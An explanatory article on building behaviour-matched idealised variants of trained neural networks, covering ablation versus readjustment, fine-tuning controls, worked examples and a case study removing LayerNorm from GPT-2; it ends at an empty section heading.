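# Behaviour-matched idealised variants: finding which parts of a neural network's architecture produce a behaviour

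## What question does an idealised variant of a network answer?

A behaviour-matched idealised variant is a copy of a trained neural network in which a researcher has simplified, fixed or removed one part of the design, then adjusted the rest until the copy's output matches the original's again. Researchers build these copies to learn whether the altered part produces a particular behaviour. If the copy behaves the same without the part, a network can evidently have the behaviour without it. If the outputs still differ after the adjustment, the part probably did something that the rest could not take over. It is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from these results, because "the network needs this part" can mean several things.

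### Trained networks and their parts

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Its designers choose the architecture, which is the number of layers, the operation each performs and how they connect. Training then sets the parameters, which are mostly weights (numbers that multiply a signal) and biases (numbers added to it). Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, one per pixel, then layers of 20 and 10 units, then 10 outputs, one per digit. Each unit in the middle layers takes a weighted sum of the values before it and passes the sum on if it is positive. The layer sizes and the rule for passing on sums are part of the architecture. Training set the 15,980 weights (this network has no biases), and the trained network classified 94.64%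 of 10,000 new images correctly.

Training lowers a network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. Language models usually use cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token (a word or a piece of one), averaged over a text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind on an already trained network, usually for a much shorter time. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) defines a behaviour as a distribution of inputs on which the model's loss stays below a chosen threshold, so one can test whether a copy still has the behaviour by measuring its loss on those inputs.

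Nearly all language models use an architecture called the transformer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it in terms that later work on the internals of these models has adopted. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which copies information from the stream at one position into the stream at another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and resembles a small version of the digit network. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the sum into a score for every possible next token.

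Normalisation layers sit wherever a head or an MLP takes input from the stream, with one more before the final matrix. The common kind, LayerNorm, rescales a vector $x$ by the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its own entries:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned parameters and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that neighbouring layers can absorb everything in this formula except the division by $\sigma$. Because $\sigma$ changes with the input, no fixed weight can replace it exactly.

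### A component that only adds a constant

An architectural component is a part of the network specified by its design, such as a normalisation layer or an attention head, as opposed to the numbers the network learned. The standard way to test a component is ablation, which means removing it or replacing its output, leaving every other parameter unchanged, and measuring the change in loss or accuracy. Meyes and colleagues borrowed the idea from neuroscience, where experimenters damage tissue and observe which abilities suffer. In their digit network, ablating one unit of the first middle layer lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and ablating another lowered it by 1.4.

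*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) credits the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda with the example of an attention head that adds 100 to the residual stream whatever the input. If a researcher sets the head's output to zero, every later layer receives values 100 lower than those it was trained on, and performance may collapse. This makes the head look vital, even though its output carries no information about the input. If the researcher instead removes the head and adds 100 to a neighbouring bias that feeds the same stream, the network computes exactly what it did before.

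The original network is the target network, and the copy without the head is an idealised variant of it. Moving the 100 into the bias is called readjustment. Suppose the next layer computes $y = Wh + b$ and the $j$-th entry of $h$ always equals $c$. Then we can drop that entry and replace $b$ with $b' = b + cW_j$, where $W_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W$, without changing $y$ for any input. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) notes this equivalence for single neurons.

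Real components are seldom perfectly constant, but some are close. In the affine recurrence study, the researchers replaced the outputs of first-layer heads in the transformer with their averages over 1,000 samples. This doubled the mean squared error, but only from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

Readjustment can also replace a component whose value varies, provided the other parts carry the same information. *Bio-inspired Machine Learning* (2022) gives the simplest method. Suppose a neuron's value $x_1$ is roughly a weighted sum of the other neurons' values, $x_1 \approx c_0 + \sum_j c_j x_j$. A later unit $i$ that received $x_1$ with weight $w_{i1}$ can get nearly the same total without it if one adds $w_{i1}c_j$ to its weight on each remaining neuron $j$ and $w_{i1}c_0$ to its bias. Where no such formula exists, researchers fine-tune the copy to find the new settings.

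If a large share of a variant's weights can change, the variant may match the target by performing the task in a new way. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) recomputes only the output layer after each removal, but still calls this a substantial intervention because that layer holds about half of all the weights in its small two-layer networks.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

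The head that adds 100 shows why two questions need separate answers. The first is whether the trained network relies on the head, and it does, because zeroing the head damages the network. The second is whether a similar network could do without the head, and it could, if one bias were changed. A researcher who reports only the first answer will credit the head with an important role, when it does little more than add a constant that a bias could supply.

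Ablation tests whether a trained network relies on a component, because everything around the component stays as training left it. The result depends on what replaces the missing output (zero is one of several choices in use) and on whether the experimenter removed everything they meant to remove. *Refit the Probe* (2026) examines a common test in which researchers find a direction in a model's internal state that encodes some variable, delete that direction and record the drop in accuracy. The variable often remains available in the other directions. The drop then measures how badly the deletion disturbed one encoding, and is weak evidence of whether the model needed the variable.

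To find out whether a nearby network could do without a component, one has to build the readjusted variant. In an early example, Meyes and colleagues ablated groups of filters (pattern detectors) in VGG-19, a large image-recognition network, and then trained the damaged network further. Most of the lost accuracy came back within a single round of this "recovery training", even when they had ablated up to 80% of the filters in one layer. When such retraining succeeds, it shows that a nearby network can do without the component, because the retrained network is an example of one.

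A failed attempt shows much less, because another route might have worked. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) replaced the varying $\sigma$ in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with a constant. Doing this in all layers at once damaged the model beyond repair, but doing it one layer at a time, with fine-tuning in between, produced a working model. The word "close" also needs a measure, which here was about 500 million tokens of extra training, a fraction of the original amount.

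A third question is whether the network needed the component to learn the behaviour. To answer it, researchers have to train a network without the component from the start. Batch normalisation, an older relative of LayerNorm, shows why the other two procedures can't answer this question. During training, it rescales signals using statistics of the current batch of examples, but afterwards it uses fixed averages. In the finished network it therefore only multiplies and adds constants, which the neighbouring parameters can absorb completely. The finished network never needs the layer, and this is clear without an experiment. But engineers introduced batch normalisation to stabilise training, and being able to remove it afterwards is not evidence that training would have gone well without it.

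Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, compared removing blocks from a trained network with training a network that never had them. The networks label each position of a simulated genetic sequence, and the blocks widen the stretch of sequence that each label can draw on. Removing the blocks lowered accuracy by 0.3511, while training without them lowered it by 0.0423, about an eighth as much. Tian traces most of the difference to normalisation layers inside the blocks, which also supplied a summary of the whole sequence. Removing the blocks removed that summary, but the network trained without them still got it from its remaining normalisation layers. When normalisation worked on each position separately, removing the blocks lowered accuracy only 1.2 times as much as training without them.

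Neither of Tian's figures is a mistake, and neither of them answers the question about a nearby network. Tian did not fine-tune the ablated network, and a network that starts from random weights may settle on a different solution from one that starts from the trained weights. The procedures differ in where the remaining parameters start and whether they may move:

| Question | Procedure | The other parameters | LayerNorm in GPT-2 |
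|---|---|---|---|
| Does this network, as trained, rely on the component? | Ablation | Keep their trained values | Yes: with a constant scale and no fine-tuning, the model fails |
| Could a network close to this one do without it? | Idealised variant with readjustment | Start at their trained values and move | Yes, with a small rise in loss |
| Did the network need it to learn the behaviour? | Retraining from scratch | Start at random values | Unsettled: toy models have learned without normalisation, but Baroni and colleagues expect that to work only at small scale |

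The word "ablation" adds to the confusion. In interpretability research it normally means removing a part from a trained network, while in the results tables of architecture papers it often means retraining the network without that part. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) uses the word only in the retraining sense, and contrasts ablation with methods that show which inputs an existing model relies on. A reader needs to know which was done before comparing two ablation results.

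### Idealisation and approximation error

The word "idealised" comes from the philosophy of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes an idealised model as one involving "a deliberate simplification or distortion of something complicated", made so that people can handle or understand it. Frictionless planes are the classic example. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the London Underground map, which leaves out detail and straightens tunnels that bend. Sullivan adds that an explanation of a neural network idealises another model rather than the world. This is a practical advantage for idealised variants because the variant and its target are both networks, so a researcher can run them on the same inputs and compare them.

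*Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2012) distinguishes an approximation, which is an inexact description of a system, from an idealisation, which is a second system, real or fictitious, whose properties describe the first inexactly. Norton's example is a body falling through a thin medium. Its speed obeys $dv/dt = g - kv$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $k$ is a small friction coefficient, so $v = gt$ is nearly right early in the fall. The equation $v = gt$ is an approximation when it describes this body, while a second body falling in a vacuum, for which the equation holds exactly, is an idealisation.

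On this usage, "the scale $\sigma$ in GPT-2 is roughly constant" is an approximation, and a copy of GPT-2 with a constant scale is an idealisation. Norton warns that one cannot always turn an approximation into an idealisation. His cases concern infinite limits in physics, but a similar problem arises in GPT-2. Heimersheim reports that $\sigma$ varies little from one input to the next, apart from the first token and end-of-text markers. The approximation is therefore fairly accurate, but the copy with a constant scale does not work until someone readjusts it.

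*Between Laws and Models* draws the line slightly differently, in that idealisation changes the problem as posed, while approximation enters in solving it. It concedes that philosophers have no established usage. This distinction fits the practice well, since fixing $\sigma$ changes the problem. The output mismatch that remains when fine-tuning stops is an approximation error, which nobody chose and which has to be measured.

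However, the researcher knows in advance only the distortion they introduced deliberately. Fine-tuning may shift every other parameter in the network, and no one chooses those shifts or can list their effects. An idealised variant therefore combines one deliberate change with many accidental ones, so a match in output needs further tests before it counts as an explanation of the target.

### Names for the practice

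The practice has no settled name. Heimersheim writes of removing a component by fine-tuning, and other work uses the terms constrained retraining, circuit replacement or architecture conversion. Research on making networks smaller has its own terms for closely related steps. *Unfolding and Shrinking Neural Machine Translation Ensembles* (2017) uses "shrinking" for deleting a neuron and having the outgoing weights of the remaining neurons make up for it. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) uses "mean-shift compensation" for moving a deleted neuron's average output into the next bias, and *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* uses the term "pruning with refitting". *Circuit Condensation* (2026) is less closely related and describes extra training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer of the connections between components. Much of the pruning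 work aims to make networks need less computation, so it often reports how well a smaller network performs without trying to explain what the deleted part did.

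## How is a matched variant built and scored?

Building and scoring a variant involves comparing four networks: the target, the target with one component altered, the altered copy after readjustment, and the target after the same extra training. The steps are:

1. State the behaviour: which inputs, which measure of agreement, and how large a mismatch still counts as a match.
2. Choose the component and the simpler thing that will take its place.
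3. Make the substitution, change nothing else, and measure the rise in error. This is the removal effect.
4. Readjust the remaining parameters.
5. Give the unmodified target the same extra training. This network is the fine-tuning control.
6. Subtract the control's error from the readjusted variant's error. The difference is the residual effect.
7. Compare the variant with the target on inputs that played no part in the matching.
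8. Repeat with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the order of the training data and any random starting values.

Published studies often skip some of these steps, so it is worth checking which ones a study carried out before relying on its result.

### Choosing the measure and the substitute

Whether a variant counts as matched can depend on the measure. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, deleted one of the 36 layers of the language model Qwen3-8B. Perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) rose by 2.5% on Wikipedia text. Accuracy fell from 66.2% to 49.6% on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. It did not fall on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. With a tolerance of 5%, this variant matches the original in perplexity but not on LAMBADA.

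Models with equal scores can also behave differently. Two image classifiers can each be right on 80% of images and still disagree on 40% of them, if they never misclassify the same image. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) examined language models trained to imitate larger ones and found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between the smaller model's performance and its agreement with the larger one.

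It is safer to compare the outputs directly. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, use two measures for this. Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which both networks rank the same answer first. Average predictive KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) takes every answer into account:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

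Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the target gives to answer $j$ on input $i$, and $q_{ij}$ is the variant's probability for the same answer. The sum is zero only if the two networks give identical probabilities on all $n$ inputs.

High agreement can also mislead. A network that is right on 75% of inputs and another that is right on 95% must agree on at least 70%, even if neither was trained to resemble the other. Stanton and colleagues allow for this by training a second imitator from an independent original and checking whether the first imitator agrees with the first original more than the second imitator does. The same check would work for idealised variants, using a second variant built from a separately trained target.

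Garcia treats an average KL below 0.05 as negligible, and one between 0.05 and 0.10 as a change that fine-tuning might repair. But the average can be low even when the KL is high on some prompts. Copying weights between layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small, gave an average KL of 0.036 over 100 prompts but 0.25 on the worst prompt. A researcher who cares about rare inputs should also set a tolerance for the worst case.

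The choice of substitute matters as much as the choice of measure. In GPT-2 Medium, deleting one well-chosen layer raised perplexity by about 5%. Merging two neighbouring layers by averaging their weights also makes the network one layer shorter, but it raised perplexity by 677%. We therefore learn little from the effect of removing a layer unless we know what, if anything, replaced it.

Removing many units may also do damage just because there are many of them. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) controls for this by removing the same number of units at random and averaging over several trials. These averages can be unstable because some random draws include early layers that the network can't run without, but the comparison is still useful. In Pythia-1.4B, a research language model, Garcia found that removing a random layer raised perplexity by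 74% on average, compared with 12% for removing the layer that changed its input least.

### The two effects

Let $A$ be the target's architecture and $\theta$ its trained parameters. Let $A'$ be the variant's architecture, $\theta'$ its readjusted parameters and $\theta_c$ the parameters of the fine-tuning control. If $L$ is the error on the chosen measure, then:

$$\text{removal effect} = L(A',\theta)-L(A,\theta)$$

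$$\text{residual effect} = L(A',\theta')-L(A,\theta_c)$$

In the first formula, the variant's remaining parameters keep their trained values. In the second, both networks have had the extra training.

Garcia's fine-tuning experiment on Qwen3-8B shows why the control is necessary. It used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the trained weights and learns a small correction to some of them, in this case the weights of the attention layers. Each network had 200 training steps on Wikipedia text, about 26,000 tokens in all. The perplexities were:

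| Network | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 layers (the control) | 23.5 | 17.3 |
| One layer removed | 24.2 | 17.6 |
| Three layers removed | 26.8 | 19.0 |

For three layers, the removal effect is 26.8 − 23.5 = 3.3 and the residual effect is 19.0 − 17.3 = 1.7. The extra training made every version better at predicting Wikipedia text, including the control, which had nothing removed. Without the control, we would compare 19.0 with the original 23.5 and wrongly conclude that deleting three layers had improved the model.

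Garcia calculates from these figures that fine-tuning recovered 48% of the damage from removing three layers. That percentage is based on perplexity. Measured in loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, the removal effect is 0.131 and the residual effect is 0.094, a recovery of only 29%. The percentages differ because the extra training lowered both perplexities, and the same proportional gap is fewer points when both figures are lower. A recovery percentage should therefore always include its unit.

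The control must be trained on the same text, for the same number of steps and with the same freedom to change as the variant. Baroni and colleagues include a fine-tuned but otherwise unmodified GPT-2 in their work on LayerNorm for this reason. The control is trivial if $L$ measures the distance from the target's own outputs, because the unmodified target starts with zero error and training has nothing to correct. The residual effect is then the variant's remaining error.

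### A worked example

As an example, suppose the target is the function $f(x) = x + 2 + x^2$ and the behaviour is the three inputs −1, 0 and 1. We can treat $f$ as a tiny network with two fixed components, one that outputs the constant 2 and one that squares the input. The rest is a straight line $ax + b$, whose slope and intercept are adjustable and which training has set to $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. The target's outputs are 2, 2 and 4, and the error $L$ is the mean squared difference between the variant's outputs and the target's.

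Removing the constant changes the outputs to 0, 0 and 2. Each is 2 too low, so the mean squared error is 4. Readjusting the model by setting $b = 2$ restores every output and reduces the error to 0.

Next put the constant back and remove the square. The outputs become 1, 2 and 3, which are too low by 1, 0 and 1, so the mean squared error is $(1+0+1)/3 = 2/3$. This time the line can repair only part of the damage. The missing values are the same at −1 and 1, so tilting the line doesn't help and the best slope is still 1. The best intercept is the average of the missing values, $b = 2/3$. The outputs then miss by $1/3$, $-2/3$ and $1/3$, and the error is

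$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{9}+\frac{4}{9}+\frac{1}{9}\right)=\frac{2}{9}.$$

| Component removed | Removal effect | Residual effect |
|---|---|---|
| The constant 2 | 4 | 0 |
| The square $x^2$ | 2/3 | 2/9 |

The constant's removal effect is six times as large as the square's, but the constant doesn't matter when judged by the residual effect, like the attention head that adds 100. The square does matter by that measure, because no straight line can fully replace it.

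Retraining a network after removing parts of it can also change which abilities it loses first. *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia* (2025) trained a network to list the features of objects arranged in a hierarchy, from broad categories down to fine distinctions, and then deleted hidden neurons a few at a time. The network lost the fine distinctions before the broad ones only if it was retrained after each deletion. People with semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of what things are, also lose the fine distinctions first.

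### How much freedom to allow

In the worked example, only the slope and intercept could move. Researchers working on real networks have to choose what may change, and the choice affects what a match can show. The options below run from the least freedom to the most:

| Readjustment | What may change | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refit a bias | One constant for each affected unit | Very little, since every other parameter keeps its trained value |
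| Train only the output layer | How the last internal signals combine into an output | Whether the output layer has taken over some of the component's work |
| Fine-tune everything | Every remaining parameter, starting from its trained value | Whether the network has rebuilt the component's function elsewhere |
| Distil from the target | Every parameter, often starting from random values | Whether the two networks have anything in common besides their outputs |
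| Retrain under the constraint | Every parameter, starting from random values, with no reference to the target | Whether the outputs agree case by case or only the scores do |

There are intermediate options. LoRA, for example, gives less freedom than fine-tuning everything.

Rinaldo, Friedman and colleagues (2024), in *Left/Right brain, human motor control and the implications for robotics*, retrained only the output layer after cutting their network, because the outputs after a cut were too poor to be informative. The network controls a simulated arm with six muscles. Its two halves are modelled on the brain's hemispheres, and the links between them stand in for the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the real hemispheres. The network learned two tasks, reaching for a random target and holding the hand still while outside forces push it. The researchers trained networks from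 ten random seeds and tested cuts at seven places. The retraining after a cut lasted a single epoch (one round of training).

The output layer turns five signals into six muscle activations, so this readjustment could change only about 30 weights. After the links between the halves were cut, it restored reaching almost to its original level, but holding remained much worse. Rinaldo and colleagues conclude that one half can manage reaching alone, while the half that specialises in holding still uses signals from the other.

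At least part of the holding deficit probably comes from losing the links. The researchers also trained networks that never had the links, and these held the target for less time than networks with them. The narrow readjustment may also have contributed, because the earlier layers may have needed to change as well.

Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026) used the same kind of readjustment as a control in *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*. They added a module modelled on the cerebellum to a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries an internal state forward. The module feeds a correction into this state at every step. Silencing the module after training lowered accuracy by 37 percentage points on a memory task and by 45 points, almost to chance, on a parity task, where the network must say whether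 the last $N$ bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Retraining the output layer recovered part of the lost accuracy on the memory task and very little on the parity task.

Voce and colleagues conclude that the trained network depends on the module. Their test rules out that the output layer was misreading a state that still held the answer, but it doesn't show that a recurrent network needs the module to compute parity. In the same study, networks trained without the module solved the task for up to about 16 bits, although they had a larger recurrent layer to keep the parameter count equal. Here, too little freedom would make the module look more necessary than it is.

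Fine-tuning every parameter avoids this problem but creates another, since the network may rebuild what the researcher removed. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) deleted the neurons most closely associated with particular concepts from models that pick out names in text. Performance fell sharply, then rebounded within two epochs of retraining. After eight epochs, one of the models, DistilBERT, matched or exceeded its original score. When a variant recovers like this, the behaviour may not need what the removed component did, or other neurons may now do it. We can't tell which from the error alone, because different parameters can produce the same outputs (degeneracy).

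Training more parameters doesn't always give a better fit, either. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) reports on teaching an image generator new tasks, such as estimating how far away objects are. This is a different problem from repairing a damaged network. Training more of the parameters improved most results, but the distance estimates were most accurate when the embeddings, the parameters that turn inputs into vectors, stayed frozen.

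Distillation trains the variant to reproduce the target's output probabilities, often by lowering the KL defined above. It leaves the variant's internals largely free, but ties its outputs more closely to the target's than ordinary training does. At each position, the variant learns from the target's probability for every token, including those the target wrongly favours, instead of only from the one correct next token in a text. Distillation is therefore a good choice when the aim is to match the target's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

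Retraining under the constraint removes even this link to the original network. *Ablate, Variate, and Contemplate* (Cashman, Perer and colleagues, 2019) describes REMAP, a tool for designing small image classifiers. REMAP retrains a network without each of its layers in turn and reports the change in accuracy. Each new network trains for as many epochs as the original, to make the comparison fair. This is practical because each network takes only one to three minutes to train. The results help a designer decide whether to keep a layer, but they are poor evidence of how the original network used that layer.

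### When a variant fails to match

If a variant still doesn't match after readjustment, the training may have missed a solution that exists. Stanton and colleagues trained a ResNet-56, an image-recognition network with 56 layers, to imitate another ResNet-56. A perfect match was possible, because both networks could have had exactly the same weights. Yet agreement never came close to the 99% that a much smaller network reached on handwritten digits. Training on more images helped only modestly. Stanton and colleagues identify difficulties in optimisation as a key reason, because the imitator did not fully agree with the original even on the images used to train it.

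The same thing can happen in the worked example. Suppose we use gradient descent to approach the best intercept instead of solving for it directly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to the best intercept. After five steps, the variant without the constant has an error of 0.43 and the variant without the square has an error of 0.27, so the constant still looks more important. After seven steps, the order has reversed, with errors of 0.18 and 0.24. Stopping at five steps would therefore rank the components wrongly, even though adjusting the intercept alone can perfectly repair the variant without the constant.

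The fine-tuning control can reveal some of these failures. Garcia also trained every parameter of GPT-2 Medium for 100 steps, once with all 24 layers and once with one layer missing. Perplexity rose from 19.2 to 20.8 in the complete network and from 20.2 to 22.1 in the shorter one. The formula still gives a residual effect of 1.25, larger than the removal effect of 0.98. But the training made even the complete network worse, so the result doesn't show how well the shorter network could do.

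An improvement in the control doesn't prove that the variant was trained well, because the variant starts further from the target behaviour. Before treating a component as irreplaceable, researchers should at least train for longer, try other step sizes and make the change gradually, as Heimersheim did with GPT-2's LayerNorm. It also helps to test the training method on a component with a known repair, such as one that adds a constant. If the method can't find that repair, its failures on other components are not evidence that they are irreplaceable.

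### New inputs and repeated runs

A successful match also needs checking, because a variant can match the target on some inputs and differ on others. Suppose we add one more unit to the variant without the square, and this unit computes $|x|$ and has an adjustable weight. With that weight set to 1, the variant computes $x + 2 + |x|$. Its outputs on the inputs −1, 0 and 1 are 2, 2 and 4, the same as the target's, because $|x|$ and $x^2$ are equal on those inputs. At $x = 2$, however, the variant gives 6 and the target gives 8, and at $x = 10$ they give 22 and 112.

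The variant had three adjustable numbers (the slope, the intercept and the new weight), enough to reproduce any three outputs on these inputs, so its perfect match was not evidence that it had captured the square. Adding adjustable numbers makes a match easier to achieve and so less informative, unless the behaviour also covers more inputs.

A variant may match the original on new inputs from the same source as the old ones but differ from it on other inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, then simplified the vectors that determine the second layer's attention pattern, without retraining the simplified copies. With only four dimensions left in those vectors, a copy made nearly the same predictions as the original on new sequences whose bracket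 patterns had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the copy's predictions often differed from the original's.

A variant can also err by doing better than the original network. When Friedman and colleagues forced the second layer to attend to a single position, the variant followed the original closely on most tests but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. Measured only by accuracy, this mismatch would look like an improvement. Variants should therefore be scored by their agreement with the original, and the test inputs should include kinds that the matching did not cover, such as longer sequences or unfamiliar structures.

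Finally, a small residual effect may be due to chance. Garcia's figure for one missing layer, 0.3 points of perplexity, comes from 50 test sequences and is reported without a spread across seeds, so it is hard to tell whether it differs from zero. With $S$ runs, a researcher can report the average residual effect with its standard error, $s/\sqrt{S}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation across runs. If the variant and the control in each run receive the same training data in the same order, some of the random variation cancels when their errors are subtracted.

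The question determines what should vary between runs. Readjusting the same target several times shows how much the result depends on randomness in fine-tuning. To learn whether a finding holds for other networks of the same design, researchers also have to train new targets, as Rinaldo and colleagues did with ten seeds. Training new targets is easy for an arm controller with ten units in each layer, but for a large language model it means repeating the most expensive part of the work.

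## Does a trained GPT-2 still need layer normalisation?

GPT-2 can run without any layer normalisation if the layers are removed gradually while the model is fine-tuned. Heimersheim first did this with GPT-2 Small, and Baroni and colleagues extended it to all four sizes, from Small (124 million parameters) to XL (1.5 billion). On ordinary web text, the resulting models predict almost as well as unmodified GPT-2 models given the same extra training. However, they tend to be overconfident, and the largest fails badly on three documents.

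### A constant in place of the standard deviation

The variant replaces each LayerNorm with a simpler operation, which Baroni and colleagues call FakeLN:

$$\text{LN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta \qquad\qquad \text{FakeLN}(x)=\frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

LayerNorm computes $\sigma$ afresh for every token. In FakeLN, $\bar\sigma$ is a single number, the average of $\sigma$ over all the tokens in a batch of training text, and it stays fixed from the moment of the swap. GPT-2's neighbouring layers can then absorb the whole operation. (In other architectures, even removing the subtraction of $\mu$ takes some care. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) sets out structural conditions under which this can be done exactly.)

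If $x$ doubles, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ double too, so the output of LayerNorm doesn't change. But FakeLN passes the doubling on to the next layer.

This probably explains why the model breaks when every layer changes at once. When Heimersheim tried it, the loss either became NaN or stayed far above 20. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8. Neither study isolates the cause, but the first token of a text is a likely candidate. In GPT-2 Medium, its vector grows to a length of about 3,600 in the early layers, close to ten times that of other tokens. LayerNorm brings all these vectors to the same scale. A constant suited to ordinary tokens leaves the first token's vector nearly ten times too large for the layers that receive it. Those layers then add outputs of the wrong size to the residual stream, and no later normalisation corrects them.

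### The order of removal

Heimersheim removed the layers one at a time. The first token and the end-of-text marker had a separate, larger constant until near the end of fine-tuning.

It also helped to split the normalisation in front of each attention layer in two. An attention head uses queries and keys to decide which positions to read from, and values to decide what to copy from them. All three normally receive the same normalised vector. Fixing the scale for the values caused more trouble than fixing it for the queries and keys, so the values came later. Baroni and colleagues kept this order, working from the first layer to the last within each group:

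| Normalisation removed | GPT-2 Small, training steps | GPT-2 XL, training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Before each MLP | 20 to 42 | 50 to 238 |
| Before the queries and keys | 44 to 66 | 242 to 430 |
| Before the values | 68 to 101 | 434 to 716 |
| Before the final matrix | 104 | 722 |
| End of fine-tuning | 300 | 800 |

Each step used about half a million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Small therefore needed about 157 million tokens and XL about 413 million, or 2.6 times as many for a model with 12 times as many parameters.

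Loss usually jumped after a removal and then recovered. The largest jumps came from removing the MLP group, which the researchers did first, but exploding gradients (updates so large that they wreck the parameters) were most common with the value group. In some runs, the researchers could remove all the MLP normalisations at once, or all those for queries and keys, but they always had to leave gaps between removals for the values.

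An early version of the procedure worked on Small but not on the larger models. The remedy was an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty added to the ordinary training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}=\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(\sigma_t-\hat\sigma)^2$$

Here $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of token $t$'s vector just before the final normalisation, $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The target $\hat\sigma$ is the average of $\sigma_t$ over all tokens except first tokens and end-of-text markers. The penalty still applies to those tokens, so training pulls them towards the scale of the rest. Once all the vectors have a similar scale, dividing by a constant has nearly the same effect as dividing by $\sigma_t$.

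In the finished Medium variant, the first token's vector has a length of only about 300 to 500. Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without the auxiliary loss, so it seems to be part of how the model adjusts to a fixed scale. Fine-tuning therefore changed how the model handles the first token, as well as repairing its output.

### What the removal cost

The study compares each variant with the original GPT-2 and with a fine-tuning control trained for the same number of steps on the same schedule. The table gives the average loss on three sets of text. The OpenWebText set contains pages held back from training. The Pile is more varied and includes source code and legal documents. Its filtered version leaves out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText. The last column is the residual effect (variant minus control).

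| Model and steps | Text | Original | Control | Without LayerNorm | Residual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 300 | OpenWebText | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| | The Pile | 2.845 | 2.851 | 2.885 | 0.034 |
| | The Pile, filtered | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.065 |
| Medium, 500 | OpenWebText | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| | The Pile | 2.516 | 2.575 | 2.658 | 0.083 |
| | The Pile, filtered | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.063 |
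| Large, 600 | OpenWebText | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| | The Pile | 2.532 | 2.623 | 2.750 | 0.127 |
| | The Pile, filtered | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.009 |
| XL, 800 | OpenWebText | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |
| | The Pile | 2.444 | 2.467 | 130.22 | 127.75 |
| | The Pile, filtered | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.017 |

On OpenWebText, all four variants performed better than their originals, but the controls improved more. Comparing the variants only with the originals would therefore hide how much removing layer normalisation hurt performance. The same kind of comparison would have hidden the damage when Garcia deleted layers from Qwen3-8B.

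On the filtered Pile, the control has the opposite effect. The Large variant is 0.081 worse than the original, but the control is 0.073 worse even though it keeps all its normalisation layers. Fine-tuning therefore caused most of the difference, and removing the layers added only 0.009. Baroni and colleagues report a gap of 0.03 to 0.1 on this text, comparing each variant with the better of the original and the control, which here is always the original. Measured against the controls, the gap is 0.009 to 0.065.

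The control was trained without the auxiliary loss, so it isn't a perfect match. Some of the residual effect may come from forcing the vectors to a common scale rather than from removing LayerNorm. A second control, with both LayerNorm and the auxiliary loss, would separate these two causes.

A residual effect of 0.067 means that perplexity is about 7% higher, and 0.025 means about 2.5%. Heimersheim roughly estimated that shrinking GPT-2 Small from 117 million parameters (an older count for the same model) to 93 million would raise the loss by 0.05. An increase of that size is acceptable in a model meant for research, but Heimersheim would not expect anyone to accept it in a commercial product.

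### What the variants showed about GPT-2's internals

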